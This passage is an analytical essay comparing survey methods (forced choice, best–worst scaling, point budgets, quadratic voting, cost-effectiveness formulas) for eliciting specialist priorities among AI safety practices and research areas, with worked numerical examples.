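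Forced choice also doesn't measure how much specialists support each practice. A group that thinks all 27 practices are essential could produce the same selection rates as a group that thinks audits are mildly useful and the other 26 are a waste of time. A government deciding whether to require unlearning would learn from the 9% that specialists prefer other practices, but not whether they think unlearning is worth doing at all. The ratings are better evidence on that question, since half of the specialists thought unlearning would be effective against CBRN threats.

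People who want developers to adopt the whole portfolio of practices also object that publishing a ranking could encourage developers to drop whatever comes 24th. But a developer that can't afford the whole list will leave some practices out anyway, and specialists are probably better placed than a finance director to choose which ones.

### Asking for both

The obvious remedy is to ask for both ratings and choices in the same survey. The ratings show which practices respondents accept, and the choices show which of those they would put first. Uuk and colleagues used both selection rates and agreement across the four risks to recommend eight priority practices, with outside audits first.

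Combining ratings and forced choices works well when the two lists agree, as they do on audits and unlearning. They disagree on prohibiting high-stakes applications, which came sixth in the choices and 24th in the ratings. A regulator would consider a ban early or hardly at all, depending on which list she trusted. The best response to such a conflict is to go back to the specialists and ask why they picked a practice that many of them had rated poorly. Otherwise the researcher has to choose the priority herself.

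The order of the questions matters too. Consumer researchers found that people's ratings of personal values were less crowded at the top of the scale when they first ranked the values, or picked the most and least important, than when they rated them straight away. But a survey meant to compare its agreement shares with those from 2023 should put the ratings first, because ranking or picking beforehand would change the ratings.

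One version of best–worst scaling, called anchoring, also measures the level of support. After each set, the researcher asks whether all, some or none of the practices in it are worth adopting, and uses the answers to estimate the score above which a practice counts as worth adopting. Sawtooth Software's *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* recommends anchoring for researchers who need to know whether items are important, not only their relative importance. It also reports that best–worst scores classified respondents more accurately than ten-point ratings did. The company sells software for best–worst surveys, so independent tests would carry more weight.

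None of these combinations removes the effects of acquiescence or vague wording from the ratings, or from any threshold that depends on them. A threshold question can reduce these effects by giving respondents an acceptable way to say no, for example by offering the options "worth requiring by law", "worth recommending" and "neither".

A follow-up to the 2023 survey could be short. Specialists would rate the practices as before, then choose five to make compulsory from the 17 that had at least 45 supporters, as a legislator with room for only five would have to. If they chose at random, each practice would be chosen by about 29% of them on average. With 51 respondents, any practice chosen by more than about 42%, or fewer than about 17%, would stand out from chance. This would show more about most of the 17 than the original ratings could. But all five choices would count equally. Military-grade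 security and internal review before publication would each use up one choice, although a developer would have to spend far more on the first.

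## Budget allocation and cost-effectiveness scores

In a budget allocation question, each respondent divides a fixed sum, such as 100 points, among the practices, so giving more points to one leaves fewer for the rest. Researchers then average the points each practice received. Unlike picking a fixed number of practices, this method lets respondents give one practice ten times as much weight as another.

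Two specialists can rank three practices in the same order and still disagree about them:

| Practice | Ranked by both | One specialist's points | Another's points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 1 | 35 | 80 | 57.5 |
| Information security | 2 | 33 | 12 | 22.5 |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 32 | 8 | 20.0 |

If a developer started with incident reporting instead of audits, the specialist who gave audits 80 points would mind a lot, while the one who gave them 35 would hardly mind. Best–worst scaling would not show this difference, because both specialists would give the same answers to every set.

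### What a point stands for

Points can stand for importance or for money, and the two can lead to very different answers. A bug bounty programme costs little, so a specialist who considers it essential might give it 20 points for importance but only 2 if the points were a company's money. If respondents aren't told which is meant, some will assume importance and others money, and nobody can interpret the average.

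Respondents also need to know what the developer already does. A specialist who thinks red teaming is vital would give it no new money if the developer's red team were already big enough. A researcher could settle both matters in the question:

> A developer already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and monitors them after release. It is about to move 100 more employees to safety work for one year. How many of them should work on each of the following practices?

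If a survey asks respondents to allocate staff for a year, an answer of 30 for audits means that 30 people would spend the year on audits and nothing else. The question still leaves out costs other than staff time, such as a delayed release.

Some cities use similar formats to let residents decide how to spend public money. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) had respondents vote on projects both by ranking them and by dividing points among them. Respondents rated how well each method let them express their preferences, giving ranking an average of 6.06 out of 10 and points 7.63, and 75% preferred points. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes research in which dividing a fixed sum between options gave more detail about people's priorities but was more demanding than choosing between them.

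### Quadratic voting

Point allocations can misrepresent respondents' priorities if respondents want to influence the result. Suppose a specialist cares about outside audits and red teaming in the ratio 4 to 3. Every point, from the first to the hundredth, does more for what she wants if it goes to audits. She would therefore give audits all 100 points, although she cares about red teaming three quarters as much.

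Quadratic voting prevents this by making each extra vote for the same item more expensive. Respondents get a budget of credits, and *n* votes on one item cost *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and ten cost 100. With 100 credits, the same specialist could choose among these plans, counting each audit vote as worth 4 to her and each red-teaming vote as worth 3:

- 10 votes for audits: cost 100, value 10 × 4 = 40
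- 8 votes for audits and 6 for red teaming: cost 64 + 36 = 100, value 8 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 50
- 7 votes for each: cost 49 + 49 = 98, value 7 × 4 + 7 × 3 = 49

Her best plan is to buy 8 and 6 votes, matching the ratio in which she cares about the two practices. In general, someone who wants the most from her credits should buy votes in proportion to how much she cares about each item. She can also buy votes against an item, which a ranking doesn't allow.

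Economists designed quadratic voting for group decisions in which people pay for votes with real money. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that as the number of voters grows, the outcome approaches the best one for the group as a whole. That result gives little reason to trust the method in a survey of fifty specialists voting with pretend credits, so the case for using it in surveys depends on experiments.

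### How it compares with Likert items

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) asked registered American voters about ten policies. Voters were randomly assigned to answer on a seven-point Likert scale, by voting with 100 credits, or both ways in turn, and between 1,048 and 1,095 people completed each version. Two of the policies, background checks for gun buyers and equal pay for women and men, were almost as popular as AI safety practices are among specialists.

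On the Likert scale, opinions on equal pay were heavily bunched at the favourable end (a skewness of −1.43, where 0 is symmetric). With credits, they were spread much more evenly (−0.24). Part of this difference is automatic, since someone who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten policies can cast only three votes on each. But the credits also made people revise their answers more often, on 35% of the policies compared with 8% on the Likert scale.

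On the Likert scale, one respondent took the strongest possible position on every policy except deporting illegal immigrants. When voting with credits, the same person put the most votes on guns, health care, abortion and fighting ISIS, and far fewer on the minimum wage. Among people who answered both versions, 13.1% took a strong position on at least eight of the ten policies on the Likert scale, compared with 7.2% when voting with credits.

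Spreading answers out is useful only if the differences are real. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested this on 3,551 Americans by checking whether answers predicted behaviour. It randomly assigned people to Likert items, Likert items plus a question on the issue's personal importance, or a budget of 100 credits. Respondents then learned they were in a lottery for one of forty $100 prizes, and could promise part of any winnings to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration.

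Credits predicted these donations significantly better than Likert items did. In a smaller second round four months later, respondents could write to their senators about two bills and punish or reward another participant for his political donations. The link between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong with credits as with Likert items. Adding the importance question to Likert items strengthened the link by at most half, and the increase was never statistically significant. But the second round was too small to show that credits predicted behaviour better than the importance question, which is much easier to add to a survey.

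Most people strongly supported equal pay on the Likert scale, so their answers showed little about who cared most. With credits, the share of women was larger among people who gave it more votes. Similarly, credits might show that developers' staff care less about outside audits than academics do, even if both groups tick "strongly agree".

*I can show what I really like* (2021) extended quadratic voting from public policy to research on how people use technology. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), the group behind its experiments, reports comparing survey answers with how much of a $35 prize participants said they would give to each of several charities. Quadratic votes matched these amounts better than Likert answers did, and medium and large vote budgets worked better than small ones. In the group's preliminary results, neither a budget in which each vote cost the same nor quadratic prices without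 a budget did better than Likert items. If that holds up, asking respondents to divide 100 points may improve on Likert items less than one might expect.

Quadratic voting has drawbacks too. Quarfoot and colleagues showed people a 90-second video explaining it, and respondents rated the quadratic survey slightly lower than the Likert version (7.9 out of 10, against 8.5). Many people also seemed to spend leftover credits on policies they were neutral about, so a single vote may not reflect a preference. In the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of people given credits dropped out, against 1% of the others. At those rates, a survey of 51 specialists would lose two or three more people with credits than without.

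A long list of practices leaves respondents few credits for the ones they favour most. One vote for each of fifty practices would use half of a 100-credit budget, and a second vote for just 16 of them would use nearly all the rest. With a list of 17 practices, two votes for each would use 68 credits and leave 32 for favourites, so researchers should either shorten the list or increase the budget.

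### Ten million dollars for every research area

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) named a sum of money and asked AI specialists to judge 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI, such as monitoring AI agents. These areas are topics that funders could support, not practices that developers could adopt. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the fields they knew and gave 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area.

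Respondents rated two statements about each area on a Likert scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on "tractability", was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

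| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Theory of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

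Naming a price made the questions harder to agree with. Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to include. Of the remaining 76, 40 averaged at least 4 on importance, but only 17 did on tractability. Specialists considered access control very important but doubted that $10 million would make much progress on it.

Respondents considered a hypothetical $10 million for each area separately, with no overall budget, so they could approve ten areas, or $100 million, without giving anything up. Funding all fifteen areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions would cost $150 million, so a funder with $30 million would have to choose three of them.

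The scores are a weak guide to that choice. Predicting new abilities came first because all three people who rated its importance answered "strongly agree". If one had answered "agree" instead, its promise score would have been 19.83, and it would have come third. The score also multiplies two levels of agreement rather than measuring risk reduction per dollar, so an area that scores 20 need not be twice as good an investment as one that scores 10.

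O'Brien and colleagues took it as a strong signal that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. With about ten areas to rate, that was easy to do. If a respondent had a 30% chance of rating any given area at least 4 on both questions, the chance of doing so at least once in ten areas would be:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

That is 51 or 52 people out of 53, even though most individual ratings would have fallen short. The researchers had also invited people who were first authors on important publications in each area, so many respondents were probably judging the value of funding their own field. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous.

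### Importance divided by difficulty

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) scores 68 possible projects for protecting AI systems and dealing with AI-enabled attacks, rating both how much each project matters and how hard it would be. Authors at the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND led the work. Many of the projects are for governments or whole industries, though some concern developers directly.

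Fourteen people at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and averaged them. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take, including coordination and organisational complexity as well as money. Finally, two researchers searched for existing work on each project. The formula for cost-effectiveness was:

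importance / (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that a new project would share the credit equally with those already under way. If one group is working on a project, a second group would get half the credit.

Turning a 5 into 100 avoids an agreement ceiling, because a project needs top marks to get a high score. But it also gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence. A project that nine people rate 3 and one rates 5 scores (9 × 1 + 100) / 10 = 10.9, while a project that all ten rate 4 scores 10.

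| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Protecting models with secure hardware while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
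| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | about 39 |
| Specifications for top-level red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | about 14 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |

The last column is importance divided by cost-effectiveness. Among the twenty projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five and the last column by a factor of several hundred, so the cost-effectiveness ranking depends mostly on how easy and how neglected a project is. The resource hub ranked first even though its importance was less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's.

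By the original scores, only one project, the auditing protocols, is among both the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective. Two lists of ten picked at random from 68 projects would share one or two. Because importance is part of the cost-effectiveness formula, the lists should overlap more than that unless the important projects tend to be harder or more crowded.

The agenda's published lists have two projects in common, the risk management framework for agents and the sharing of information about threats and incidents. Gekker and colleagues merged three similar projects on information sharing, which freed a place on the importance list for the framework. They also left auditing out of the cost-effectiveness list, although it had the second-highest score.

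Irregular sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. The agenda discloses that several of its recommendations, including those on red teaming and auditing, could expand the market for these services. It also discloses that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop. Two authors own shares in Irregular, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

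The experts who scored the projects were not the authors, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured the companies. Audits also did well in the earlier surveys, which had no such connection to Irregular. But the scores depend on judgements, such as what counts as an existing effort. If the researchers had found no existing work on a project, counting one effort would have halved its score.

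Sorting by a ratio of this kind would have picked the right three practices in the earlier example with a budget of eight. But neither the experts nor the specialists whom Schuett, Uuk and O'Brien surveyed with their colleagues had to divide a fixed budget among developers' safety practices. Someone may have run a survey that required this, but it isn't among the main surveys in the field.

### Who pays, and who knows the price

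A single budget doesn't show who bears the burden of each practice. If a government requires outside audits, the developer pays the auditor and assigns staff to help, customers wait longer for the new model, and officials have to read the reports. A specialist dividing the developer's money might think registering large training runs is one of the best ideas on the list but give it nothing, because the main expense would fall on the government. Survey designers therefore have to specify whose budget is being divided, and they could ask a separate question about the government's.

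Specialists may also not know what practices cost. Someone who understands how to test a model for dangerous capabilities may have no idea what military-grade security would cost a company with thousands of employees. Gekker and colleagues dealt with this by asking different people about importance and effort, but only seven people scored effort. If auditing takes twice the effort they estimated, its cost-effectiveness would fall from 1.74 to 0.87, and its rank from second to fourth. Secure hardware would stay far below the top ten even with an error of that size.

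Researchers could instead list an estimated cost beside each practice. Specialists could then concentrate on judging how much good each practice would do, which is what they know about. The estimates could be wrong, but every respondent would use the same ones, and other researchers could check them.

Respondents can also exaggerate to influence the result. Suppose that fifty specialists divide 100 points among five practices and would honestly give each practice 20. If five of them give all their points to security, its average rises to:

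(45 × 20 + 5 × 100) / 50 = 28 points

Suppose 50 respondents each divide 100 points among five practices. If 45 of them split the points evenly and five give all their points to security, security's average rises from 20 to 28 points, or 40%. Reporting the median as well would help, because it would still be 20 points. Quadratic voting would also reduce the effect of the five respondents. An even split of 100 credits gives each practice about 4.5 votes, and putting all 100 credits into security gives it 10, so the same five people would raise its average from 4.5 to about 5.0 votes, or 12%.

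Specialists have a reason to misstate their priorities if they expect the result to guide regulators. Someone who thinks audits deserve 40 points, but expects everyone else to support them, might move her points to something less popular. If many respondents do this, audits will look less important than they think audits are.

### When an audit has nothing to check

Giving each practice its own share of the points assumes that each is useful by itself, which the portfolio argument disputes. Suppose that an auditor's job is to check a developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities. If the developer hasn't run any tests, the auditor has nothing to check and the audit is worthless. A developer has 100 units to spend:

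| Plan | Cost | Reduction in the risk of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 40 | 0 percentage points |
| Capability tests alone | 60 | 2 percentage points |
| Tests and audit | 100 | 5 percentage points |
| Stronger security | 100 | 4 percentage points |

Thirty of fifty specialists believe these figures and give 60 points to tests and 40 to audits. The other twenty think the tests are unreliable and give all 100 points to security. The averages are:

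- Stronger security: 20 × 100 / 50 = 40
- Capability tests: 30 × 60 / 50 = 36
- Outside audits: 30 × 40 / 50 = 24

Security comes first, although most specialists preferred to combine tests and audits, because the combination's 60 points were split between two entries. A developer that divided its budget according to the averages would do even worse. It would have 36 units for tests that cost 60, 24 for an audit that costs 40, and 40 for security that costs 100. If partly funded practices achieve nothing, it would spend its whole budget without reducing the risk, even though each specialist proposed a sensible plan.

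The points would also mislead a developer that could afford only 40 units. It might see that audits got 24 points and cost exactly 40 units, and buy an audit with nothing to check.

Researchers can avoid this by offering "capability tests with an outside audit" as a single item, which would have received 60 points to security's 40. But they have to know in advance which practices depend on each other, and a list of fifty has too many pairs to check one by one. They could first ask specialists to mark any practice they would not fund without another. A conjoint experiment could also detect the dependence, if respondents valued an audit much more in packages that included tests, but with only a few dozen specialists it could test a few pairs at most.
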